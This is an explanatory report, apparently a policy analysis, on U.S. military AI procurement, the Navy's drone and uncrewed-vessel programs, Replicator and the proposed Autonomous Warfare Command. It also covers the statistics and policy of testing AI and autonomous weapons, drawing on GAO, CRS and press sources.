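GAO heard about difficulties from the four agencies that made the 13 purchases and from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's standards institute. It took the problems that most of them raised, sorted these into six areas and confirmed that all five agencies faced each one. This method is good at finding problems that government buyers share, but it would tend to miss those that only military buyers face, such as an enemy who tries to fool the software.

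Agencies had too few data scientists and software engineers to help write requirements and judge proposals. The clearest case was at Veterans Affairs, where staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. The study gives no comparable Pentagon example, but Maven officials said they had formed teams of computer scientists, testers and security experts to inform buying decisions.

**Data and intellectual property.** Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, had trouble deciding, before a purchase, which rights they needed to keep future contracts competitive. They held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had not obtained certain rights when it bought its damage-assessment software, so it could not share the model's results with state and federal partners. Some more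 experienced officials advised the government to prioritize owning the data over owning the algorithm.

Army officials on Project Linchpin said the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI. Using an existing contract is quicker, but it can limit what the buyer may ask for. Emergency management officials used one for their disaster-planning tool and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award.

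The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. Officials found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries and added performance requirements to later contracts.

Officials at the standards institute said well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems vary so much. Maven's managers tried several vendors on fairly small contracts before committing to larger ones.

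Linchpin officials said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure needed to keep it running. Licenses can cost even more. One proposal for AI on the XM-30 would have charged the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the offer and began looking for a cheaper licensing arrangement.

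### Cyclops from requirement to use

The XM-30 is an infantry fighting vehicle that the Army plans to operate with a minimal crew, and Cyclops is software that uses computer vision to improve the vehicle's targeting. GAO describes the program's purpose and the rejected price, but the steps below are a hypothetical account of how such a purchase could go wrong, based on difficulties officials described to the auditors.

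A good requirement for software that helps the crew recognize enemy armor would name the types of vehicle, the distances, the weather and light, the acceptable rates of misses and false alarms, and how fast the software must work on the vehicle's own computer. Without these details, each bidder could demonstrate its product on images that suit it, and the Army could not compare the results.

The contract then has to specify who may use the data and software. Cameras on the XM-30 would collect images that could improve the model, and the Army would need to own those images and their labels if it ever wanted another company to do that work. The license has to specify whether the yearly fee covers new versions. The Army saw the $300,000 price while it could still turn the vendor down, which would have been much harder after engineers had built the software into the vehicle.

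If the requirement set no threshold, testers could report that the software recognized 80 percent of the targets, but not whether it had passed. The test images matter as much as the threshold. White House guidance from April 2025 told agencies that the data for independent evaluations should be hidden from the vendor and resemble real conditions as closely as possible. If the Army had no images of its own from the right terrain, it might have to rely on the vendor's.

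Suppose the vehicles go to a unit in a snowy region and accuracy falls. The Army would see a defect and expect a free repair. The vendor could answer that the contract did not cover snow and that retraining is extra work the Army must pay for. A clause on monitoring and retraining, agreed before the sale, would settle that dispute cheaply. Without the clause, the Army would have to pay for retraining, sue the vendor or use software it no longer trusts.

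### Lessons that nobody has to record

Officials at all the selected agencies told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned, including standard contract clauses, through an online repository run by GSA. Officials said, and GAO's review of the policies confirmed, that none of the four agencies that made the purchases required staff to collect such lessons. Senior leaders said this was still true of the policies in effect in September 2025.

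The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped its suicide-risk search in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra expense. Staff did not record any lessons, although the department has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. At the Pentagon, Maven's managers had learned to start with small contracts and tighten the requirements as they went, but Defense Department policy did not require them to share this with the Army's Cyclops team or anyone else.

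GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and send them to the repository, and all four agreed. In July 2026, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open and had not confirmed any action on them. The study offers only limited evidence that sharing lessons would lead to better purchases, because it did not compare agencies that do and do not share them.

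### New clauses and a dispute over terms of use

The Pentagon can issue standard AI contract language when the White House orders it to. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo with templates for buying large language models. Staff can use the templates to choose what a vendor must disclose, request it in the solicitation and require it in the contract. The templates implement a 2025 executive order that requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. They would not help the Army specify a target recognizer, but the memo's attachments acknowledge the general problem that a reseller usually has less information about a model than its developer.

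GSA's own AI contract language took effect on October 19 after changes that industry groups had sought (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Secretary of Defense create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

The most public contract dispute of 2026 was over how the department could use a model it had bought. GAO noted that the department's January 2026 strategy called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In February the administration designated Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*,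 write that the department has since made deals with other AI firms that appear to give it more control. They also cite press reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The department had come to depend on a product before agreeing with the vendor on how it could be used. The companies GAO interviewed in 2023 had warned about this kind of dependence on one vendor.

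### The case for buying faster

Many officials think the larger danger is moving too slowly. Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that a standard federal contract can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying innovation. A detailed requirement may also commit the buyer to the wrong technology. One GSA official compared today's AI market to the early search engines and warned agencies against choosing the next AltaVista. The January 2026 strategy puts speed first. Maven is some evidence for this view, because the Pentagon started it without clear requirements and military commands now use it.

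GAO accepts much of this. Major weapon programs now take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and GAO expects the average to rise. In a passage reposted by the website OrangeSlices AI, GAO criticized programs that fix their requirements years in advance and risk delivering a system that is already obsolete. It cites as a better example leading companies that design and test in repeated short cycles. Under this approach, the buyer starts with a measurable goal and a small contract, tests what arrives, and revises the requirement before spending more. The White House guidance also encourages agencies to describe the outcome they want and leave the method to the vendor.

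The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much an agency must write down before it starts. Maven's managers ended up close to GAO's position, since they kept their 90-day work cycles and added firmer requirements to each new round of contracts. Short cycles have limits for weapons. GAO noted in 2023 that officials from the Joint AI Center and the Defense Digital Service had warned against rushing out a basic first version of AI for combat, because it needs more data and testing than ordinary software and can behave unexpectedly in use. GAO has not measured how much time requirements add to an AI purchase, so its case rests more on accountability than on speed.

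The military services began rewriting their requirements policies in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, compared their plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans gave users and other interested parties a say in managers' decisions, but they did not fully adopt development in repeated cycles. They also did not let the managers of related groups of programs make their own trade-offs, partly because the services hesitated to give up that much control.

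## Drones and uncrewed vessels

In 2021 the Navy published a plan to develop its uncrewed aircraft, ships and undersea vehicles around the jobs they could do together, instead of one vehicle at a time. By March 2025 it had not carried out the plan.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is the short public version of a classified report from the same month. The audit ran from January 2023 to March 2025. The auditors interviewed over 200 Pentagon and Navy officials and visited the naval warfare centers and squadrons that do most of the development and testing of these systems at sea. The public version omits classified details of the Navy's plans and equipment, so it gives the conclusions with little of the supporting evidence.

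### Ten years of agreeing on the problem

The Navy wants to rely less on the battle group, in which an aircraft carrier travels with several escorts and sometimes a submarine. Its strategy documents call for a more spread-out fleet, with many smaller uncrewed craft alongside the large crewed ships. Commanders could then send an uncrewed vessel where they would hesitate to send a crewed one.

Senior Navy leaders had known for over a decade that they would have to change the service's organization and processes to get drones and uncrewed vessels quickly. GAO found that turnover among those leaders and shifting priorities slowed the changes. The Navy had worked on robotic systems for several decades but had turned few of them into programs that buy equipment for the fleet. GAO does not name the leaders or show which projects stalled when one of them left, so it is hard to tell how much turnover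 mattered compared with a shortage of money.

Officials also told the auditors that nobody had formally defined who was responsible for what, which caused confusion and wasted effort. GAO had reported the same problem in 2022.

### How the budget starves shared software

An uncrewed vessel needs sensors, control systems and software that let it steer, avoid collisions and work with other vehicles. An uncrewed aircraft or undersea vehicle needs much of the same technology. The Navy's budget makes it hard to pay for, in roughly these steps:

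1. The Navy divides requirements, money and purchasing among air, surface and undersea.
2. Within each of these domains, uncrewed systems compete with crewed ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, many of which are priority programs. That leaves little money for drones.
3. A program is more likely to win money for a definite vehicle, so managers have an incentive to fix the vehicle's requirements at the start.
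4. Each program counts only its own need for the shared technology, so no budget contains the Navy's total need.
5. Each program buys its own version, takes whatever the builder offers or does without.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a common autonomy package costs $90 million, and that aircraft, ship and undersea programs could each buy a narrower one for $40 million. No single program manager has a reason to buy the common package, so the Navy spends $120 million on three packages that may not work together. If each program had only $35 million, none could afford even its narrower package, although their combined $105 million would cover the common one.

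Software is also easy to neglect because it is a small part of what a program office manages. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), its July review of the Pentagon's costliest weapons, software accounts for about 1 percent of the estimated cost of the Navy's MQ-25 refueling drone and about 7 percent for its Triton surveillance drone, and autonomy is only part of that software.

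GAO's remedy is to manage robotic systems as a portfolio under one leader. In the example, that leader would see the combined need, buy the common package once and require each vehicle to accept it. The leader could also move money from a vehicle that tests badly to one that tests well, without waiting for another domain to give up its share. However, the leader would still have to compete for money with carrier and submarine programs. Some software also will not transfer, because an undersea vehicle mostly has to navigate without the radio and satellite signals that an aircraft uses.

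GAO recommended that the Navy organize robotic systems as a portfolio with consistent leadership, plan a shift to developing shared capabilities in repeated cycles, and define everyone's responsibilities. The Navy agreed orally in March 2025 but sent no formal comment letter. GAO still lists all three recommendations as open.

In September 2025 the Navy Secretary put one acquisition executive in charge of robotic and autonomous systems to speed up purchases. The Secretary also paused all new purchasing decisions and contract actions for these systems while staff planned the new structure. Staff were still writing the plan in January 2026.

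In the NDAA for fiscal 2026, Congress gave portfolio executives authority over the plans, budgets and execution of their assigned programs. It also repealed a requirement that the Navy choose an existing program executive officer to lead its purchases of autonomous technology. GAO had suggested loosening that requirement so that the job could go to someone with enough authority to do it.

In September 2026 the Navy created another body, a center to work out how the fleet should use robotic systems (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). The center could help the Navy write better requirements, but the acquisition executive is still responsible for buying the systems.

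### The large surface vessel and the Orca

The Navy's two largest robotic vessel projects were the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel and the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, known as Orca. GAO found that the Navy fully defined and fixed the requirements for both early on. Both programs then had problems that GAO associates with long schedules and equipment that cannot adapt to new needs.

The Navy has dropped the large uncrewed surface vessel. According to GAO, medium-sized prototypes were more capable than the Navy had expected and useful for more missions. The Navy now plans a family of Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicles that will take over some of the larger vessel's jobs. Companies will have to prove their designs, manufacturing and vessels' autonomy before they can compete for work. Congress provided $2.1 billion for the medium vessels in July 2025, and program officials have since described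 a $4.3 billion plan under which industry would have up to 65 vessels for lease by fiscal 2031.

As of January 2026, GAO could not tell how much the new program would use repeated cycles of development. The program's requirements combine the top-level requirements of the large and medium programs. If the Navy finalizes that combined list early, it could repeat the mistake it made with the large vessel.

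Orca is an undersea vehicle about the size of a railroad car. The Navy began developing it in fiscal 2017 to meet an emerging need to lay undersea mines. In September 2022 GAO reported that the effort was at least $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate and at least three years late. In July 2026 GAO reported that the delay had grown to about five years. The Navy received a test vehicle in December 2023 and the first prototype in September 2025. It expects the other four prototypes by January 2027, more than a year later than it had forecast in 2025.

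Orca's contractor had trouble finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth. A shared autonomy package would not have solved those problems, so the program's delays are weak evidence for GAO's argument about divided budgets.

To save time, the Navy's Orca undersea vehicle program used proprietary software that Boeing had already written for its own vehicle, Echo Voyager. The Navy reported that it had no license for data rights, could not inspect the software and depended on Boeing to change it. It now plans to buy more data rights. For its next large undersea vehicles, the Navy has set up a separate project with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, to test and buy commercial designs. Its requirements were still in development in January 2026.

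### Uncrewed aircraft and the fast track

The two Navy aircraft programs in the July assessment are also late. The program for the MQ-25, a carrier-based drone that will refuel other aircraft, reported a delay of two and a half years in reaching its first operational capability. It blamed difficulties in building the first test aircraft and in qualifying parts. It also reported a seven-month delay on its test-aircraft production line after a machinists' strike at Boeing.

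Triton, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, is already in service, but the Navy has delayed its next major upgrade by 18 months, to March 2029. The program blamed a shortfall in development funding in fiscal 2024. GAO also cites a September 2025 finding by the DoD inspector general that the Navy had deployed Tritons with unresolved technical problems that could prevent certain missions.

GAO's assessment contains little on the Air Force's best-known drone project, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The project is not among the 12 Air Force programs that GAO assesses individually. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) reported in February that the program had entered its next phase of developmental testing. That announcement comes from the service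 buying the aircraft and is not an independent check of their cost, schedule and technology.

Programs on the Pentagon's fast track, formally the middle tier of acquisition, are supposed to produce a working prototype or field equipment within five years. GAO rates technologies on a nine-level scale and generally considers them mature at level seven, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. According to the July assessment, of 40 programs that entered the fast track between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies, some of them at level three or four.

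Pentagon policy allows programs to enter the fast track with immature technologies. It reserves the fast track for technology mature enough to prototype or field within five years and excludes programs that mainly develop new technology, but it does not define how mature that is. Nine of the programs that entered with several immature technologies had made limited progress on them. Eleven programs started without identifying their critical technologies, including the XM-30, the Army vehicle that would carry the Cyclops targeting software. The Army took seven years to list that vehicle's critical technologies and then judged several of them immature.

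GAO contrasts these programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of starting with mature technology, because the F-15EX updates an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s. The 40 programs also include satellites and missiles, so the 45 percent figure is not specific to drones.

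GAO recommended that fast-track programs start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### Replicator's missed target

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an attempt to get around its slow process for buying cheap drones, and promised to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose some. The aim was to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles and to make an enemy spend an expensive interceptor on each cheap drone.

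The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that only hundreds of systems were in the field by the summer of 2025, according to one former defense official. If that is right, Replicator delivered less than half of its goal of "thousands", which means at least 2,000. The Pentagon withheld most details for security reasons, so outsiders have little evidence for checking the official's account.

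Replicator avoided one weakness of the Navy's budgets when the department picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control, including software that lets different systems work together. The researchers cautioned that swarming, in which drones coordinate a mission among themselves, would probably need further advances in AI or communications. Under GAO's fast-track standard, the military should develop swarming software separately while fielding drones that can work without it.

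CRS listed issues that Congress could raise:

- Does Congress know enough about Replicator to judge it? Some members had found it difficult to get information.
- What will it cost in total, and which programs will lose money to it? The department asked to shift $300 million from other uses in fiscal 2023, obtained $200 million more for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.
- Can the chosen drones cover the distances in the Pacific and cope with its weather?
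- Can the Pentagon's buying system meet the schedule? Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House committee in October 2023 that it could not, except in very limited circumstances.
- Will the systems comply with the Pentagon's AI principles and its policy on autonomous weapons?
- How many people will the services need to operate thousands of drones, and how will they train them?

CRS noted that Congress could order regular reports or direct GAO to review the initiative. It also reported that some observers wanted funding not tied to a single year, while others might object that this would weaken Congress's control over yearly spending. In July 2024, the DoD inspector general announced an investigation into whether the chosen systems would meet the need. CRS still described it as under way in January 2026, five months after the deadline for fielding the drones.

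### From one drone office to the next

Responsibility for cheap drones has moved several times since 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025 edition) names the Defense Innovation Unit as Replicator's lead. In August 2025 the Defense Secretary moved the second part of Replicator, which covers defense against small drones, to a new joint task force. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since taken over from Replicator, but Congress has left most of the money requested for the group out of its regular bills.

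On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the services recruit, train and equip them. The new command would do some of both, because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". An interim team called Project Agincourt would prepare for the command, with a target date of October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The military departments are also phasing in new career paths for people who work with autonomous systems.

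A November 30 memo from the team's leaders set deadlines to send guidance to the forces by December 4, confer with Congress on the command's legal powers by December 31 and send the President a nominee for commander by January 7, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A new combatant command needs authorization in law. If Congress does not authorize the command, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Vincent's reports on the command do not explain what will happen to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

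A single command could do for all the services what GAO wants a portfolio to do for the Navy, but that will depend largely on who controls the money. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command. If the services keep separate drone budgets, the new headquarters might be able to do little more than coordinate them.

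The Navy's experience with leadership turnover is a reason to put delegated powers in statute. A later Secretary could withdraw them with a memo, but would need Congress to repeal a law. Passing one may take time. Cancian (2026) wrote in *Reshaping Defense* that all of the initiatives Hegseth had announced face a long process, although some have bipartisan support.

### Buying early in wartime

Supporters of faster buying argue that war has made delays more harmful. Observers have estimated that Ukraine used as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against Russia. When both sides change their tactics quickly, a drone that takes ten years to develop may be useless by the time it arrives. Hegseth concluded that the military needs a system built to adapt, in which troops and engineers learn from use. In *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), the Pentagon credited its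 Drone Dominance program with delivering thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, but the number delivered does not establish how well the systems worked.

GAO also favors speed, so the two sides differ mainly over how much unproven technology a program should take on at the start, and the record on that is mixed.

The Navy's medium surface vessel is the strongest example in favor of buying early. By trying prototypes at sea, the Navy learned that it could do without a larger, more complicated ship. Replicator also offers some support, because even hundreds of drones in two years is fast compared with the decade or more that a major weapon program usually takes. But Replicator bought small systems that companies had already largely developed, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast the Pentagon could field a new kind of vessel.

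Orca is the clearest case against rushing. The Navy started it to meet an urgent need and took a shortcut on software, but nine years later it is still waiting for most of the prototypes. The urgency did not help the contractor build pressure vessels. Accepting the first prototype before every part was ready made more sense, because the Navy could begin testing at sea sooner and was committed to only one unfinished vehicle.

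The Triton program told GAO that its aircraft had flown more than 15,000 operational hours and had largely met monthly mission requirements over the past year. The program had also delivered more than 20 software updates since the aircraft entered service in 2023. Commanders therefore got useful surveillance years before the Navy fixed every fault, but they had to work around missions the aircraft might not be able to perform.

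The need for wartime speed is a weaker reason to buy the MQ-25 before testing is done, because the job of refueling jets from a carrier changes far more slowly than drone fighting in Ukraine. The aircraft first flew in April 2026, and the program received approval to start production in May. The Navy plans to acquire three production aircraft before it finishes developmental testing in early 2028, and it plans to finish cybersecurity tests in October 2028. If the tests find a serious fault, the Navy may have to rebuild aircraft it has already bought.

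Buying early therefore makes the most sense for cheap equipment that already works, or for a few prototypes of something new. A drone's low price offers less protection when many drones run the same software. A badly designed wing affects one model, which the military can stop buying, but a fault in shared navigation or targeting software could affect every drone that uses it, and troops might not discover it until thousands were in the field.

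## Testing AI and autonomous weapons

Testing is the Pentagon's main chance to find a software fault before it spreads to thousands of drones. In a December 2025 report on test policy, GAO described the three kinds of test the department uses. Contractors and government engineers do developmental testing before initial production, while changes are still fairly cheap. Operational testing takes place under realistic conditions before full production or deployment, and traditionally uses units from the first small production batch. Live-fire testing examines how well a weapon destroys its targets and how well a system survives enemy fire.

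The under secretary for research and engineering sets policy for developmental testing, and DOT&E sets it for operational and live-fire testing. The military services run the tests. By law, DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of every major weapon program. Department policy encourages developmental and operational testers to share data, so that later trials can build on earlier ones.

This sequence suits a tank or a missile, because engineers have mostly settled the design by the time troops try it, but software that learns from data may keep changing for as long as anyone uses it.

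### Why the usual method breaks down

Testers cannot try a weapon in every situation, so they use the results of the tests they run to predict how it will behave in other conditions. If a missile's motor works at the coldest and hottest temperatures it is likely to meet, engineers have good physical grounds to expect it to work in between. With ordinary software, they can read the rules and write a test for each one. A machine-learning model has no such list of rules, and a small change in its input can change its output. A model that recognizes a tank in bright sun and in deep shade may still miss one that is half in shadow.

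Rule-based AI, such as software that diagnoses aircraft faults using mechanics' rules, avoids this problem because testers can treat it much like other software. GAO's February 2022 report on AI for weapons also described a possible future type of AI that could adapt to new situations without retraining. For example, an autonomous ship could maneuver in weather it was not trained for, so testers would have to judge behavior that nobody had planned.

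Pentagon research officials told GAO at the time that the department was just starting to explore deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI, and had none in use. The department has since signed agreements with four leading AI companies, so testers now face a harder problem than the one the 2022 report describes.

Correct performance is also harder to define for general-purpose models. An image either contains a tank or does not, so testers can mark a recognizer's answer right or wrong. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a model's summary of an intelligence report is acceptable, and they cannot measure a failure rate until they agree on what counts as a failure. During the contract dispute of early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the frontier AI systems of the time were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".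 The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him and reports no public sign that the department is using any frontier model inside such a weapon. No published test of a frontier model in a weapon supports or contradicts his statement.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a company offers software that picks targets for an attack drone, and the drone completes 300 trials without choosing the wrong object. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare fault may not have come up in those trials.

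If the drone fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives testers an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. For 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. A drone that failed 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about one time in 20.

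| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the military used the drone 2,000 times, a 1 percent failure rate would mean about 20 wrong targets. To lower the bound on the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, testers would need about ten times as many trials.

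These numbers apply to a single mix of conditions. If the drone had to work in three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain, against an enemy using camouflage, decoys, jamming or no countermeasures, there would be 192 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent in each would take about 57,600 trials without a failure, or almost eight years at 20 trials a day.

Testers could instead spread 300 trials at random across all 192 combinations, an average of fewer than two each. If the software always failed in exactly one combination, such as decoys in a snowy town at night, there would be about a 21 percent chance that none of the trials included it. Testers would then be correct to conclude that the drone fails less than 1 percent of the time, since one combination in 192 is about half a percent. But a unit fighting in those conditions would see it fail every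 time, and an enemy who discovered the weakness would try to recreate them.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If a camera records 3,000 frames on one flight, the frames show much the same scene and count for far fewer than 3,000 trials. Running the same image through the same model a thousand times may add no new evidence.

Updates require more testing, because the 300 trials are evidence only about the version that flew in them. If the vendor retrains the model on images of snow, its accuracy in the desert may fall, so strictly speaking testers have to start the trials over. They can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored images and repeating live trials mainly where the answers differ, though they would miss changes that show up only in the field. They also have to know that an update happened. In the White House's *National Security Presidential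 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump told national security agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but only under conditions that the simulator's builders thought to include. For this reason, DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2024 annual report that testers must combine digital models with live data to check and update the models.

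### Shortages of data, ranges and skills

The Pentagon has had trouble finding usable data to train AI, according to GAO's 2022 report. The shortage also affects testing, because testers need data the model has not seen. A program with only a few hundred labeled pictures of a rare submarine has to divide them between training and testing, so every picture saved for testing is one fewer for training.

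GAO also found that the department struggled to fit trained AI into weapons that were not designed for it, and to get its personnel to trust AI. A model that did well in the laboratory therefore needs more tests inside the aircraft or vehicle, where the cameras, computers and crews are different. A Joint AI Center official told the auditors that the department cannot accept low-performing AI in combat because it directly risks human life. If an AI model for precision strike failed, the military could hit a civilian by mistake. The department had started several efforts to deal with these problems, but GAO considered it too soon to assess them.

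Three years later, the Pentagon's own testers reported similar gaps. In its fiscal 2024 report, summarized in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), DOT&E said testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies, including AI. DOT&E hoped that new testing manuals would help. Its *Executive Summary* for that year lists a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems among those nearly finished. DOT&E had also set a goal of testing systems built to change over time. For AI, its *Strategy Implementation Plan* called for adequate assessment of operational and ethical performance, and for ways to keep testing and monitoring systems after troops start using them.

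In the test resources chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E listed uncrewed systems among the areas where the department must close gaps in its ability to test. It also noted that safety rules, security, cost and logistics limit live testing. A drone that may choose its own route needs a large empty range in case it flies somewhere unexpected. If the trial includes jamming, testers also have to prevent the signals from disrupting nearby civilian systems or being recorded by foreign intelligence services.

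DOT&E has an interest in asking for more test money, but other bodies have identified similar needs. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended more digital engineering, modern test facilities, a trained workforce and clearer roles for the oversight offices. In its introductory page on AI, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment describes the methods and tools for assessing the technology as still emerging.

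### Test policy written for slower programs

GAO's December 2025 report was about weapons in general, but its findings matter for AI. The auditors compared Pentagon test policies with four practices of leading companies:

- involving testers early, when managers write the plan for buying the system
- testing in repeated cycles
- using digital twins (detailed computer models of a real product) and digital threads, which link the product's design data from one stage to the next
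- collecting feedback from users throughout

GAO reviewed binding policies but not guidance, because programs don't have to follow guidance. It visited one main test organization in each military department and examined documents from eight weapon programs. The policies for urgent purchases and software contained parts of these practices, but those for major weapons and fast-track programs, which account for most of the department's weapons spending, mostly did not.

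The policy's lack of a requirement for repeated testing may be the most serious gap for programs that buy software that learns. One large operational test near the end of development would cover only a single version of the model, which the vendor might replace a few months later. Programs whose weapons contain a lot of AI can still choose to test each version.

GAO made 13 recommendations to the Secretary and the military departments. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, and GAO stood by all of them. In November 2025, after GAO sent its draft to the department, the Secretary ordered changes that included modern test infrastructure, simpler test requirements and less oversight of testing. GAO did not assess whether those changes would solve the problems it found.

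### The cut to the operational test office

The May 2025 order to shrink DOT&E had already reduced that oversight. The order covered functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO later published the number of authorized civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
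| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of "nearly 100", which fits the starting figure of 126 posts in the letter from Senator Warren's office. The 126 may include support staff whom the table leaves out. By either count, the office lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian posts within a month, and it had regained 15 by January 2026.

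The office also shortened its list of programs to oversee, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributed this to several factors, so the staff cut may not explain all of it. Before the staff cut, DOT&E had about three programs on its list for every civilian post. In January 2026 it had nearly four, and it would have had nearly six with the longer list.

The cut may remove duplicated work, because the services already have their own test organizations. But the services also want to buy the weapons, so an independent view requires some overlap between officials at headquarters and the services' testers.

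GAO based its finding that the remaining staff were overstretched on interviews with DOT&E's action officers, who each follow a set of weapon programs. They said the cuts raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and losing secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programs. These accounts come from staff of the office that was cut, and GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cut. Such a fault would be hard to find this soon, and having fewer staff makes it harder.

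The effect on AI may be larger than the totals suggest. By law, DOT&E must approve test plans for major programs, but the military buys many drones and much of its AI through smaller or faster programs. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track and other smaller programs. It also asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the department should build its own store of digital test data instead of relying on one that a contractor manages.

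Congress has so far responded mainly by asking for information. It requested GAO's review, and a congressional inquiry led DOT&E to analyze its workforce and workload. That analysis was still under way in June 2026.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Weapons that choose their own targets face extra reviews under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated March 2026) explains that the directive sorts weapons by the operator's role. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is human-supervised if operators can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as many guided missiles, attacks only the targets or target groups that a person has selected.

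The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets to a commander may therefore fall outside it, even if commanders nearly always accept the recommendations.

Covered weapons must pass hardware and software tests under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and try practical countermeasures. Each weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. It must also be robust enough to minimize the chance and consequences of failure. Testers must evaluate it again when its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning.

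None of these standards sets a numerical threshold. Testers who ran 30 trials without a failure and testers who ran 3,000 could both report that a weapon worked as anticipated, although the larger test would rule out much lower failure rates. The directive also doesn't specify how much retesting an update needs. It does not set specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Programs can therefore fit their tests to the weapon, but senior officials could approve two similar weapons on very unequal evidence.

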